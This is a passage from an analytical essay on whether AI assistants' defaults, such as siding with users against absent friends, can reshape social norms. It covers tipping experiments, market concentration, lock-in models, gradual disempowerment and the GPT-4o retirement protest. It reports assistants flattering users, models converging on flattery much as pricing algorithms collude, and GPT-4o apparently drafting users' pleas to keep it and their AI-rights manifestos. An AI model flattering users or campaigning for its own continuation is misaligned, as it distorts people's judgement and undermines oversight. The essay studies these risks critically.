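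This result is less reassuring for assistants than it looks. People in the model leave because adapting makes them worse off. A user whose assistant gradually teaches her that good friends always take her side may enjoy every conversation and so have no reason to leave. Competition protects people from rules they notice and dislike, so it would probably stop a provider from lecturing users about their absent friends, but it does much less to stop a provider from changing users' standards in a way they find pleasant.

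Competition may encourage AI companies to offer the same affirming style. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of affirming, neutral and challenging AIs, most people chose to continue with the affirming one. If three companies each offered one of these styles, the two with fewer users would be tempted to copy the most popular. A monopolist would have less reason to fear losing users to a more flattering rival, but it might still flatter them because it would gain if they used its assistant more. People's choices after a short trial also may not predict which assistant they would keep for years.

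Competition can also keep an industry using a poor rule. Hardt and colleagues show that as the number of similar companies grows, each ends up with a performatively stable model, meaning the best one for the population the whole industry has produced. In the earlier invented reconciliation figures, putting the friend's case worked best, but only among people used to hearing it. A small provider that switched to it alone would do worse at first, and many of its users might leave before getting used to the change. A monopolist could wait for people to adjust, though it would need some reason to try.

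### How a minority can tip a convention

A provider can change a norm by reaching only some people, if the rest then follow them. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority has to be to change a norm. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met a random partner, saw a picture of a face, and separately typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name.

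The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the participants, and by the end only 6% of the others, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the new name failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal threshold, and that people's emotional attachment to established behaviour could make change harder. Their model suggests that even then the minority would need to be only slightly larger.

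In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar game with language models instead of people. Each group usually contained 24 copies of one model. Each copy tried to match its partner's choice of letter and could see its own last few rounds. The groups settled on a shared letter without being told to. Confederates that kept choosing a different letter could overturn that choice, but the share needed varied widely between models. In groups of one Llama model, 2% was enough to displace the weaker of two letters, while another Llama model needed up to 67%. Groups of a third model abandoned the weaker letter without any confederates.

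They also found that a group could favour one letter even when single copies of the model showed no preference. A provider that tested its assistant alone could therefore miss a default that emerged when many copies interacted. Critics objected that such results might only reflect the models' training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the critics overlooked this group-level bias. None of the groups mixed humans with models, so the thresholds are little guide to how many assistants it would take to change a human norm.

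An assistant with a fixed default resembles a confederate in some ways. It gives the same kind of answer whatever the people around it do. One company can also place it in millions of conversations, whereas someone who wants to change a word has to win over other speakers. The outcome of these games depends on the share of encounters in which people meet the new behaviour. If half the population took a third of their quarrels to an assistant and discussed the rest with friends, people would take about 17% of all quarrels to assistants, even if everyone used assistants daily for other things.

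The comparison fails in other ways. Participants lost money whenever they failed to match a confederate, but a user loses nothing by disagreeing with her assistant about friendship. She wants to get along with her friends, whose expectations may not have changed. Assistants are also less consistent than confederates, since Claude was sycophantic in only a minority of the relationship conversations Anthropic studied. Participants chose arbitrary names for a face, whereas someone who thinks it wrong to condemn a person unheard has a reason to resist. A default is therefore likely to need a larger share of encounters than the confederates did to change a norm, and it might never cause a sudden shift.

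A default's influence also depends on whether it has a rival. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* models a network in which two groups are each committed to a different opinion. If one group is small, the other can tip the whole network by growing past a certain size. If the first group is large enough, the second gains only gradually as it grows. By this reasoning, a second big provider with a different default could keep a norm from tipping, but one with the same default would add to the first provider's committed group.

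### How concentrated and how similar assistants are

A few companies provide most of the assistants people use, though estimates of their shares vary widely. The first two rows of the table come from Lin's *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, and the third comes from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

| Estimate | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
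|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb: visits to AI websites, October 2026 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Sensor Tower: assistant apps, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Graphite: web and app sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | over 81% | – | – |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These estimates give totals from about 3,000 to more than 6,500, and American antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But ChatGPT's lead has shrunk. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that its share of web traffic fell from roughly 76% to 53% over the previous year. The web figures also leave out much of Gemini's use, since Google builds it into Android phones and other products, where people come across it without choosing an assistant.

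Hardt and colleagues warn that market share is a poor guide to power where people can open a free account elsewhere in minutes. It also counts someone who asks for recipes the same as someone who asks about every quarrel. The bigger problem is that market share doesn't show whether the companies' defaults differ. If they are the same, a user who leaves ChatGPT for Gemini is still subject to the same rule.

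OpenAI's and Anthropic's published defaults on quarrels are similar in that both steer away from giving a verdict. Models from different companies also tend to behave similarly in practice, since those that Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested affirmed users more often than humans did. That result is an average, so individual models may differ, and it covers only one kind of behaviour. Ashery and colleagues found that different models preferred different letters, which suggests that models can diverge when nothing pushes them towards one choice.

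Developers could arrive at the same default on flattery without talking to one another, because they train on much of the same text and reward answers that people like, and people often like to hear that they were right. Trivedi and colleagues point to a precedent in research on pricing algorithms, which learned to keep prices above competitive levels without explicit communication. A shared default would affect users much as collusion would, but regulators would have no agreement to find.

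Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against both monopolies and AI systems that are too uniformly aligned, so that people have a different system to turn to. Variety is also useful because people who have lived with different defaults can tell a provider things that its own users cannot.

### Academies and legislatures

Centralised control over norms is much older than AI, and people do not usually think it makes the norms worthless. In *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) compared 2,541 changes in Spanish and English usage in books from 1800 to 2008. Some followed rulings by the Royal Spanish Academy, others followed American dictionaries, and the rest had no authority behind them. Their model estimates the chance that a writer with no fixed habit follows the authority rather than current usage.

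| Source of the change | Example | Chance of following the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Academy ruling | *quando* to *cuando* | 20% |
| Dictionaries | *centre* to *center* | 2% |
| No authority | *rubbish* to *garbage* | almost zero |

At these rates, an academy ruling would halve the use of an old spelling in about three years, while dictionaries would take about 30. Amato and colleagues studied only changes that succeeded, so the figures overstate an academy's average effect. Still, one institution repeatedly changed how a whole language community wrote, and few people would describe Spanish spelling as mere self-certification.

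An assistant differs from the academy partly because the academy was often following its public. In the year of a ruling, the new spelling already accounted for about 42% of uses on average, although some of those uses may have come from writers who complied at once. The academy accepted the accented *sólo* ("only") in 1956 after long unofficial use, then dropped it in 2010. Legislatures often follow opinion too. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* observes that interventions from above are products of changing attitudes and social pressure. An assistant's provider may also follow its public, but it can introduce a default that hardly anyone asked for.

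The academy's choices were also nearly arbitrary. Hardly anyone had a defeater against *cuando*, so the academy was choosing among eligible rules, the case Gaus's argument covers. But a default about absent friends can change which rules people are able to accept. The academy also published its rulings, so a writer who preferred the old spelling knew what to object to, whereas someone whose assistant has grown more agreeable may never learn that it changed.

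Legislatures are a better comparison than academies because they decide matters on which people have defeaters, meaning reasons to give up a belief. But a legislature faces an opposition, a press, and voters who get many of their opinions elsewhere. When a government controls the schools and newspapers and then cites public support for its laws, critics call that support worthless. The history of centralised institutions therefore supports the defender only where the institution left other sources of judgement in place.

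### Holding one company to account

One advantage of concentrated control is that people know who is responsible for a bad change and who can reverse it. When an update made ChatGPT too agreeable, people knew to blame OpenAI, and the company withdrew it. By contrast, nobody is responsible for a norm that drifts because millions of people copy one another, and nobody can reverse it. For example, Spanish speakers largely replaced one form of the past subjunctive with another over two centuries, and scholars still have not fully explained why.

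Regulators can use the same advantage. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. As Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe it, the case concerned an update that moved rival services down the page and put Google's own in a prominent box. Their experiment shows how an outsider could estimate the effect of such an update. When they combined a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, the top result lost 66% of its clicks.

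The rival services had a reason to complain because they were losing visitors, but when an assistant takes the user's side by default, the user is pleased and the absent friend probably doesn't know that an assistant was involved. A regulator would also need some standard for judging the default, and if it relied on surveys of satisfied users, it would be relying on approval that the default had helped produce. Having one company to blame therefore helps only if somebody outside its influence is looking for faults. If a dozen companies have drifted into the same default, the public loses even that advantage, because each company can reply that it is following industry practice.

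### Concentration and independent judgement

A small provider can certify its own rules as easily as a monopolist can. If 1% of people use its assistant and consult nobody else about their quarrels, its rule will have shaped their standards as thoroughly as a monopolist's rule shapes everyone's, and their approval will be equally weak evidence that the rule is good. Unlike a monopolist's rule, though, the small provider's rule can be checked against the judgment of the other 99%. That check is much weaker if their own assistants follow the same default.

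Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss in connection with democratic control of AI, shows how much independent judgment can matter. The theorem says that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum caution that real voters almost never meet these conditions. Suppose 101 people judge whether a rule meets the standards they held before living under it, and each would be right 60% of the time when judging alone. If they all adopt the view of an assistant that is also right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

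| How people form their judgement | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Everyone judges independently | 98% |
| Five equally popular assistants, with unrelated errors | 68% |
| One assistant advises more than half of them | 60% |
| Five equally popular assistants, all with the same errors | 60% |

The last two rows are equal, so breaking up a monopoly gains nothing if its successors make the same mistakes. The gap between the first two rows is much larger than the gap between the second and third, so in this example, getting people to form some judgements without an assistant helps far more than adding competitors. Real users do not simply adopt an assistant's view, so the true differences would be smaller.

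Concentration therefore matters for self-certification mainly because it tends to remove independent checks. It can be objectionable for other reasons, such as the unfairness of always choosing eligible rules that suit the same people. But a monopolist could preserve much of the evidence that concentration threatens by keeping a random group of users on a different default for several years and letting outside researchers question them and the people they had quarrelled with. Twelve competing companies that had all learned to flatter users would have no such comparison group unless one of them was willing to lose customers to create it.

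## Speed and reversibility

A comparison group helps only if a provider sets it up before everyone's standards have changed and people can still reverse the change once the results come in. Speed and reversibility are separate conditions, because a norm that shifts before anyone has seen its effects can still be easy to undo, while one that spreads over a century can be almost impossible to remove.

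### How fast norms and rules change

Whether a norm changes too fast depends on how long its effects take to appear. Suppose people gradually lose friends because their assistants take their side, but nobody notices the losses for three years. If the gap between people's standards and the assistants' default shrinks by 5% every month, it will have shrunk by 84% by then, and most people will judge the losses by their new standards. If the gap takes 50 years to halve, it will have shrunk by only 4%, and nearly everyone will still judge by the old standards.

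Many older norms changed at roughly the slower pace. According to *Schools, Language, and Nations* (Blanc and Kubo, 2021), only about a tenth of France's population spoke French at the time of the Revolution. In 1794 revolutionaries hoped that schools would spread the language, but the main school laws came between 1833 and 1882. Blanc and Kubo used a natural experiment to show that state schooling then helped make French the common language. Where no authority intervened, change could be slower still. In the books Amato and colleagues studied, the older form of the Spanish past subjunctive fell from about 80% of uses to about 20% over two centuries.

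| Change | Time it took |
|---|---|
| One Spanish past subjunctive largely replaces another | About 200 years |
| French becomes the common language of France | About a century |
| Parliament repeals the usury laws after Bentham's attack on them | 67 years |
| An old Spanish spelling loses half its use after an academy ruling | About 3 years |
| OpenAI replaces one dated version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with the next, 2023–24 | 80 to 237 days |
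| OpenAI withdraws its over-agreeable update | Days |

The last two rows show how quickly a company can change a rule. Nobody has measured how long human norms take to change in response, and they may change slowly or hardly at all.

Fast updates also make mistakes quicker to fix. The unreformed Parliament blocked popular changes for decades, whereas a provider that discovers a bad default can replace it within days. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, society recovers from a shock sooner if assistants update their picture of users faster, but they warn that very rapid adjustment might make a real system swing back and forth. Their basic equations cannot produce such swings with fixed settings, but a provider that reacted to out-of-date surveys could easily overcorrect.

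However, a provider that changes its model often may not know what to repair. If a default's harm to friendships takes three years to appear, then at the 2023–24 pace the provider will have released four to thirteen more updates by that time, and it would not know which version was responsible.

### Reversing a rule and reversing a norm

People may keep the habits and expectations they formed under a rule after a provider withdraws it. In the experiments by Lyu, Teng and their colleagues, the moral shifts that chatbots produced were still there two weeks later. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports an experiment that followed 61 students for longer. One group used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days while the other worked alone, and the researchers tested both groups without it on the seventh day and again about a month later. The ChatGPT group's work was more creative while they had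 the tool, but this advantage disappeared once they lost it. Their ideas also became more alike, and that similarity persisted.

The sample was small, and having similar ideas is not the same as sharing a norm. Still, the experiment is useful because the researchers kept measuring after they took the AI away. The benefit disappeared, but the students' ideas remained similar.

How quickly a norm recovers also depends on what replaces the rule. In the earlier two-variable model with an outside pull towards 0, consider a case where the norm and the rule have both reached 0.8. If the provider sets the rule to 0 and holds it there, the norm moves halfway back to 0 in 6 steps, because the assistant now pulls people back as hard as it once pulled them away. If the provider only removes the assistant's influence, the same recovery takes 69 steps. If the provider lets the rule follow users' current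 views, with λ at 0.1, the recovery takes about 137 steps.

So the fastest repair relies on the same power over people that caused the damage, and the provider has to decide how people's standards should change. A provider that defers to what its users currently approve of avoids that decision, but it will take far longer to undo its own influence. Temporarily reducing the influence can also fail. Tomašev and colleagues simulated an assistant that weakened its influence after a shock but was slow to update its model of the user. When its influence returned after the user had adapted, the assistant partly reversed her adaptation.

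Defenders of ordinary coevolution say that people can correct the rules that shaped them, which depends on norms being reversible. A weekend rollback shows that a company can correct a rule while people still object to it, but not that people can recover a standard they have lost. For example, a French government could let every school in Brittany teach in Breton, but it could not bring back villages where children heard little besides Breton.

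Critics can call the rules self-certifying without showing that the damage is permanent. Users' approval of a rule can be weak evidence for it today even if that approval would disappear a month after the rule was removed. A quick reversal could even support the critics, because it is what Elster expected of adaptive preferences. Some critics also claim that a society could get stuck with the standards its AI systems helped to produce, but they need separate evidence for that.

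### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to supply that evidence. It defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas is dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade or disappear. Its hypothesis is that AI systems learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs back to them, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until the population settles on something false.

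In their formal model, *n* people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at each step. The people cannot talk to one another, but each tells the AI what they believe, and the AI combines these reports and announces the result. If confidence means how much evidence someone thinks they have, it grows as follows:

a person's confidence = their own measurements so far + λ₂ × the AI's last confidence

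the AI's confidence = its own measurements so far + λ₁ × the sum of people's last confidences

λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. People mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own reports. They count the same evidence again, report their increased confidence to the AI, and hear it back in the next answer.

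Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if the product *n*λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, and has no chance of settling on it if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product is 4, so each round trip multiplies the recycled evidence by four. After ten round trips, a person would give the group's first measurements more than a million times the weight of her own new measurement. In all 15 simulated runs with a product of 1.1, the group converged on a false answer.

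Here, people grow surer each time they hear their own views repeated, so new evidence counts for less and less, whereas in the models where norms eventually recover, outside influences always move people by the same fraction. A mistaken norm may therefore stay for good, rather than fade slowly, if using an assistant makes people more confident as well as changing their minds.

Qiu and colleagues describe their threshold as a weak condition because, with 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction between each person and the AI is enough. But they also note that people trust each member of a crowd less as the crowd grows. If the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as one equally reliable informant, its trust in each user, λ₁, would be 1/*n*, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that there is a true answer and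 that nobody notices the double counting. For norms of friendship, where there may be no single true answer, the model could show at most that people had stopped learning from their own experience.

They next simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, another copy playing an expert read everyone's opinion and announced a combined view, and the simulated people then revised their own. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of the scale. Views about Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two opposed camps, with an average near the middle, and ended at about 0.9 out of 1.

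Unlike real people, the simulated people received no new evidence, and language models may converge for reasons specific to such models. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that groups of models drift towards similar content even when each has a detailed persona, and that human writing on the same topics is more varied. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a recent experiment in which networks of AIs revising stories lost diversity, while networks that mixed humans and AIs kept a better balance. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to whether, or how fast, real people would converge.

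### What the ChatGPT data show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT's models through a website over a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. To measure diversity, they repeatedly picked two concepts at random and found the smallest branch that contained both. Larger branches indicated more diverse conversations. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

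Researchers tested whether the concepts in users' messages became less diverse over the year, and whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new model version.

| Test on moral, political and religious concepts | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 users | Less diverse |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 users | More diverse |
| Switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-4 | Trend turned downwards |
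| Switch to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 | Trend turned downwards |
| Switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 | Trend turned downwards |
| Individual heavy users, after allowing for time and other factors | Less diverse after updates, but not significantly (*p* = 0.07) |

Qiu and colleagues describe "drops" in diversity after releases, but they test for a change in the trend's slope on the date of the switch. They reason that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in slope suggests the update was responsible. The evidence for the last GPT-3.5 switch is weak, since four of their six measures showed no significant downward turn. Among individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two of these results were significant.

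These results are some evidence that updates affected what people talked about, but much weaker evidence for a loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the human data it learned from, and people may have found different uses for it. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why diversity fell and could not rule out every other cause. They call for experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots.

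The measure also tracks the subjects people raise, so if users all asked about abortion, diversity would be low even if half of them opposed it. A year of data cannot show that a change is irreversible, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the WildChat analysis. The 2026 study of herding examined a loop in which earlier choices shaped later recommendations without anyone retraining the models. If people respond to such recommendations in the same way, looking for changes on the dates of new releases could miss much of the effect.

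### When culture depends less on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower way a society could lose the ability to correct itself. In the summary given by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles. The argument about culture is that ideas spread and compete, and that destructive ones have always been limited because a culture that killed its members or left them unable to work tended to lose out to others. If AI does the work and produces most of what people read and watch, that limit disappears, and ideas could flourish even if they were bad for people.

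*Memetic Capture* (2026) extends this argument. It defines memetic capture as a process in which AI displaces people from making, choosing and contesting their culture, and they "can no longer recognise the displacement as such". This is self-certification on the scale of a whole culture. It is hard to test because people in such a culture would report that all was well, so any evidence would have to come from outsiders or old records.

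Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, doubts that culture would go so far wrong if AI systems were reasonably well aligned. He expects people to keep most of the money, so they would still decide which culture to pay for. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

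His reply works best for harms that anyone can recognise, such as poverty or addiction. It works less well if culture changes what people want to buy and whom they regard as flourishing. Someone who has learned to value loyalty above fairness may think a friend who cuts off all her critics has high standards. Davidson himself sketches a scenario in which people come to prefer AIs that play down long-term risks and treat warnings as attacks on their status. In that case the extra time would not help them much.

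Jedlička's main complaint is that such scenarios include feedback that worsens problems but leave out feedback that resists them. New technology has often provoked organised opposition, from the Luddites who smashed looms in 1811 and 1812 to American screenwriters who campaigned for limits on AI in 2023. He accepts that societies can get stuck with early choices because so much comes to depend on them, as happened with railway gauges.

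Given these examples, people seem less likely to accept every change passively. But the Luddites and the screenwriters knew their livelihoods were at stake, whereas a user whose assistant has made her less fair to her friends has no comparable loss to motivate her to organise.

### Whether norms should be reversible

A norm can be hard to reverse and also good, so reversibility is an imperfect test, though it is attractive because nobody can be sure that today's norms are right. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of a harmful belief that a society can lock in. By their definition, the rejection of slavery is also locked in, because it is dominant, persistent and has marginalized the alternative, yet hardly anyone would want that rejection to be easier to undo.

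The two norms differ in how well they stand up to objections. Slave-owning societies kept slavery accepted partly by denying enslaved people a voice in courts, newspapers and elections, so the people with the strongest objections went unheard. The rejection of slavery won out even though rich and powerful opponents defended slavery at length, and people can still read those defences and see why they fail. Williams would ask whether people would still reject slavery after learning exactly how their society came to do so, and most would.

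Reversibility can also be useless in practice, because a population that is content with a bad norm may never change it, even if it can. Tomašev and colleagues point out that human control takes both the ability to override an AI and the capacity to notice when that is necessary. They think flattery and excessive trust in machines can weaken people's capacity to notice without affecting their ability to override.

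Which norms a society reverses therefore matters more than how often it reverses them. Suppose two societies each start with equal numbers of good and bad norms and each reverse 32.5% of their norms within 20 years.

| | Bad norms reversed | Good norms reversed | Chance that a surviving norm is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 60% | 5% | 70% |
| Second society | 32.5% | 32.5% | 50% |

The two societies are equally willing to change, but a norm's survival counts in its favour only in the first. The remaining condition is that if a norm were bad, the people living under it would probably find out and could still change it. The rejection of slavery meets this condition, although it is very hard to reverse. Speed matters because people are less likely to discover that a norm is bad if everyone adopts it before its effects appear.

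An assistant that always defended the absent friend would probably meet the condition, because a user whose friend was threatening her would complain at once. An assistant that always took the user's side might not, even though its provider could change the default in a weekend. The evidence against that default would be friendships that ended, perhaps years later, and each time the user could conclude, with the assistant's agreement, that the friend had been as bad as she thought.

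## Exit and contestation

A user who suspects that her assistant is harming her friendships can stop using it or complain to its provider. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman named these two responses exit and voice. Exit means leaving a system, or switching to one with different rules, without losing too much. Voice means staying and trying to change it.

Exit and contestation can each keep some human practice independent of an AI rule. People who leave go on forming their standards elsewhere, so a regulator can later compare their views with those of people who stayed. People who complain can tell a provider what is wrong, which it can't learn from a cancelled subscription alone. But Hirschman saw that exit can weaken complaint, which he called voice. Nigeria's railways served their customers badly despite competition from lorries, and he thought the competition was part of the reason.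 The shippers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the railways could rely on public money, so the railways faced little pressure to improve. An AI provider could likewise lose its best critics and end up surveying only contented users.

The philosopher Philip Pettit sets a higher standard for voice than Hirschman did. In his theory, people are unfree if someone can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave whose master happens to be kind. He considers power acceptable only if the people under it can effectively contest it. They need reasons they can dispute, a channel for disputing them, and a forum that gives them a proper hearing, but they need not have consented to a decision or win every challenge. Pettit was writing about governments, but his idea can also be applied to AI as a standard for contestation, which means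 challenging a rule in a way that can get it changed.

### Leaving an assistant and leaving a norm

A person can switch assistants, change the settings or give up AI altogether, but she still lives among people whose expectations may have shifted. Suppose the friend who cancelled the trip has never used AI, but their mutual friends have grown used to AI confidants that side with whoever is complaining. When they hear the user's story, they agree that the friend behaved badly, and nobody asks for her side. She has no assistant to give up, and finding new friends is much harder than changing apps. The new friends might also have the same expectations.

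Her own standards may shift too, because people learn norms from one another. Splitting the population in the earlier two-variable model into users and non-users can show how much this matters. Suppose the provider keeps its rule at 1, and the rule and outside experience pull on users as before (α = 0.1 and *w* = 0.01). Outside experience pulls on non-users in the same way, but the rule has no direct effect on them. Each group's norm also moves towards the other's, at a rate of 0.05 times the other group's share of the population. The norms, which would be 0 without the assistant, settle as follows.

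| Non-users' share of the population | Users' norm | Non-users' norm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

These numbers are only illustrative. By the time few non-users remain, the assistant has moved both users and non-users most of the way to its rule. A researcher who surveys them then will find that the two groups nearly agree, and might wrongly conclude that the assistant has hardly changed anyone.

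The share of non-users in a society matters much more for everyday correction than for surveys. A random sample of 1,000 non-users has a margin of error of about three points whether non-users are 1% of the population or half of it. But if someone discusses her quarrels with ten people picked at random, the chance that at least one is a non-user is 94% when a quarter of people are non-users, 65% when a tenth are, and 10% when one in a hundred is. Friends tend to resemble each other, so heavy users would meet fewer non-users among their friends than they would in a random group.

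Nobody appears to have measured how large a group must be to preserve an older standard when an AI defaults to a different one. In tipping experiments by Centola and colleagues, about a quarter of a group could overturn an arbitrary convention, but preserving a moral standard is a different task. Users of rival assistants can also serve as a check, but only on behaviour their own assistants don't share.

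### Personalisation

A provider can also let users opt out of the default within its own product. ChatGPT's users can choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, according to OpenAI (2026). If such settings covered quarrels, a user who wanted to hear the friend's side could choose to hear it every time.

But personalisation may reduce complaints about assistants, as the lorries reduced complaints about Nigeria's railways. People who dislike flattery will turn it off, leaving the default to people who never open the settings. Anyone who still complains about her assistant can be told to adjust it. The absent friend has even less to object to, because the assistant is following one person's preference rather than a rule for everybody. And if assistants adjust to each user's reactions, the whole loop can run between one person and her assistant, where nobody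 else sees it.

Everyone would still share some things, such as the default settings, the range of choices, and whatever no setting can change. People could contest those together if the provider published them. No experiment seems to have tested whether personalisation weakens collective protest, so the worry is based mainly on Hirschman's reasoning. The best-known protest against a change to an assistant fits that reasoning, since thousands of people lost the same model at the same time.

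### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that people who relied on the model for life advice could lose it without warning. Users filled a Reddit question session with complaints, and Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that some were also cancelling their subscriptions. Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Within a week OpenAI restored the model for paying customers and said it would watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

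Altman also promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. In September, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was sending emotional or sensitive conversations to a different model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the head of ChatGPT defended this as a safety measure and that the practice continued.

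On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said user feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* noted that Altman had promised to keep the model for paying adults. OpenAI went ahead this time, and a month later it also retired GPT-5.1, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records.

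About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters at the end of February. By October the largest petition had 23,930 signatures, but campaigners had reduced their demands. They were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or at least to promise not to delete them, rather than to return the model to ChatGPT. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded.

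OpenAI cited GPT-4o's low use, 0.1% of users, as a reason for retiring the model. One petition objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and that free users could not choose it at all. OpenAI's default had therefore helped to produce the low use, which makes the justification partly circular. The figure is still some evidence of low demand, since most people who could have switched back evidently did not. But the share of *eligible* users would have been better evidence. If one user in twenty could choose GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice.

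### Contestation or attachment

One reading of the protest is that GPT-4o itself helped produce it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a critic's argument that the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that many of the messages asking him to bring it back were "clearly written by 4o". Kellogg (2025), *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*, preserves his posts, along with a reply that the scary thing was that people had written the messages without it. Nobody seems to have counted how many GPT-4o wrote.

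*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post based on a search through hundreds of Reddit accounts, describes users who came to publish manifestos and appeals for AI rights that a chatbot had largely written. The chatbot was usually ChatGPT, and probably GPT-4o. A search for striking cases cannot show how common they are. According to the post, the appeals for AI rights typically fitted something the user already valued.

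The most systematic evidence is Lai's (2026) *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, which analyzes 1,482 posts made on X by 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. The language of rights, such as claims to choice or consent, appeared in 16 of the 31 posts that used strong words like "forced", but in only about 15% of the others. Expressions of grief and betrayal showed no such pattern. Lai concludes that losing the choice of model helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. This conclusion is tentative because so few posts were strongly worded, and people who write "forced" may already be more likely to write about rights.

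Few posts discussed moving to another provider. Many users thought their companion existed only in that model, and one wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Hirschman used the word "loyalty" for the attachment that keeps people from leaving, and he expected it to make them speak up. Some users did try to leave by building their own versions, but those still relied on access that OpenAI sold to developers. According to a thread on the OpenAI community forum, that access is also due to end, on 14 January 2027.

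People may have protested because they were attached to GPT-4o, but that does not make them wrong. Someone who had never liked the model could still complain that OpenAI gave no notice and broke working methods people had spent months developing. Altman accepted this complaint, calling it a mistake to suddenly remove a model that people relied on for work, and OpenAI gave 15 days' notice when it removed the model again.

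The claim that GPT-4o was good for its users needs other support. In a press release, the #keep4o Community rejected talk of sycophancy and described the model as a "cognitive prosthetic" that helped people engage with others. It reported that using the model saved 98% of users mental energy for other parts of their lives. That may be true of many of them, but the evidence is users' own testimony about a model they wanted to keep. The release also cited Lai as establishing that losing GPT-4o causes a neurological form of bereavement, although Lai studied posts and did not examine anyone's brain. Altman worried that some people feel better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudges them away from their long-term well-being. Testing that would require following users for much longer and asking the people around them.

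Objections are usually better evidence than approval, but the GPT-4o protest is an exception. People who object to *removing* a familiar rule are expressing approval of it, and familiarity can easily produce that approval. The protest was therefore good evidence that OpenAI had handled the change badly but weak evidence that GPT-4o was a good confidant.

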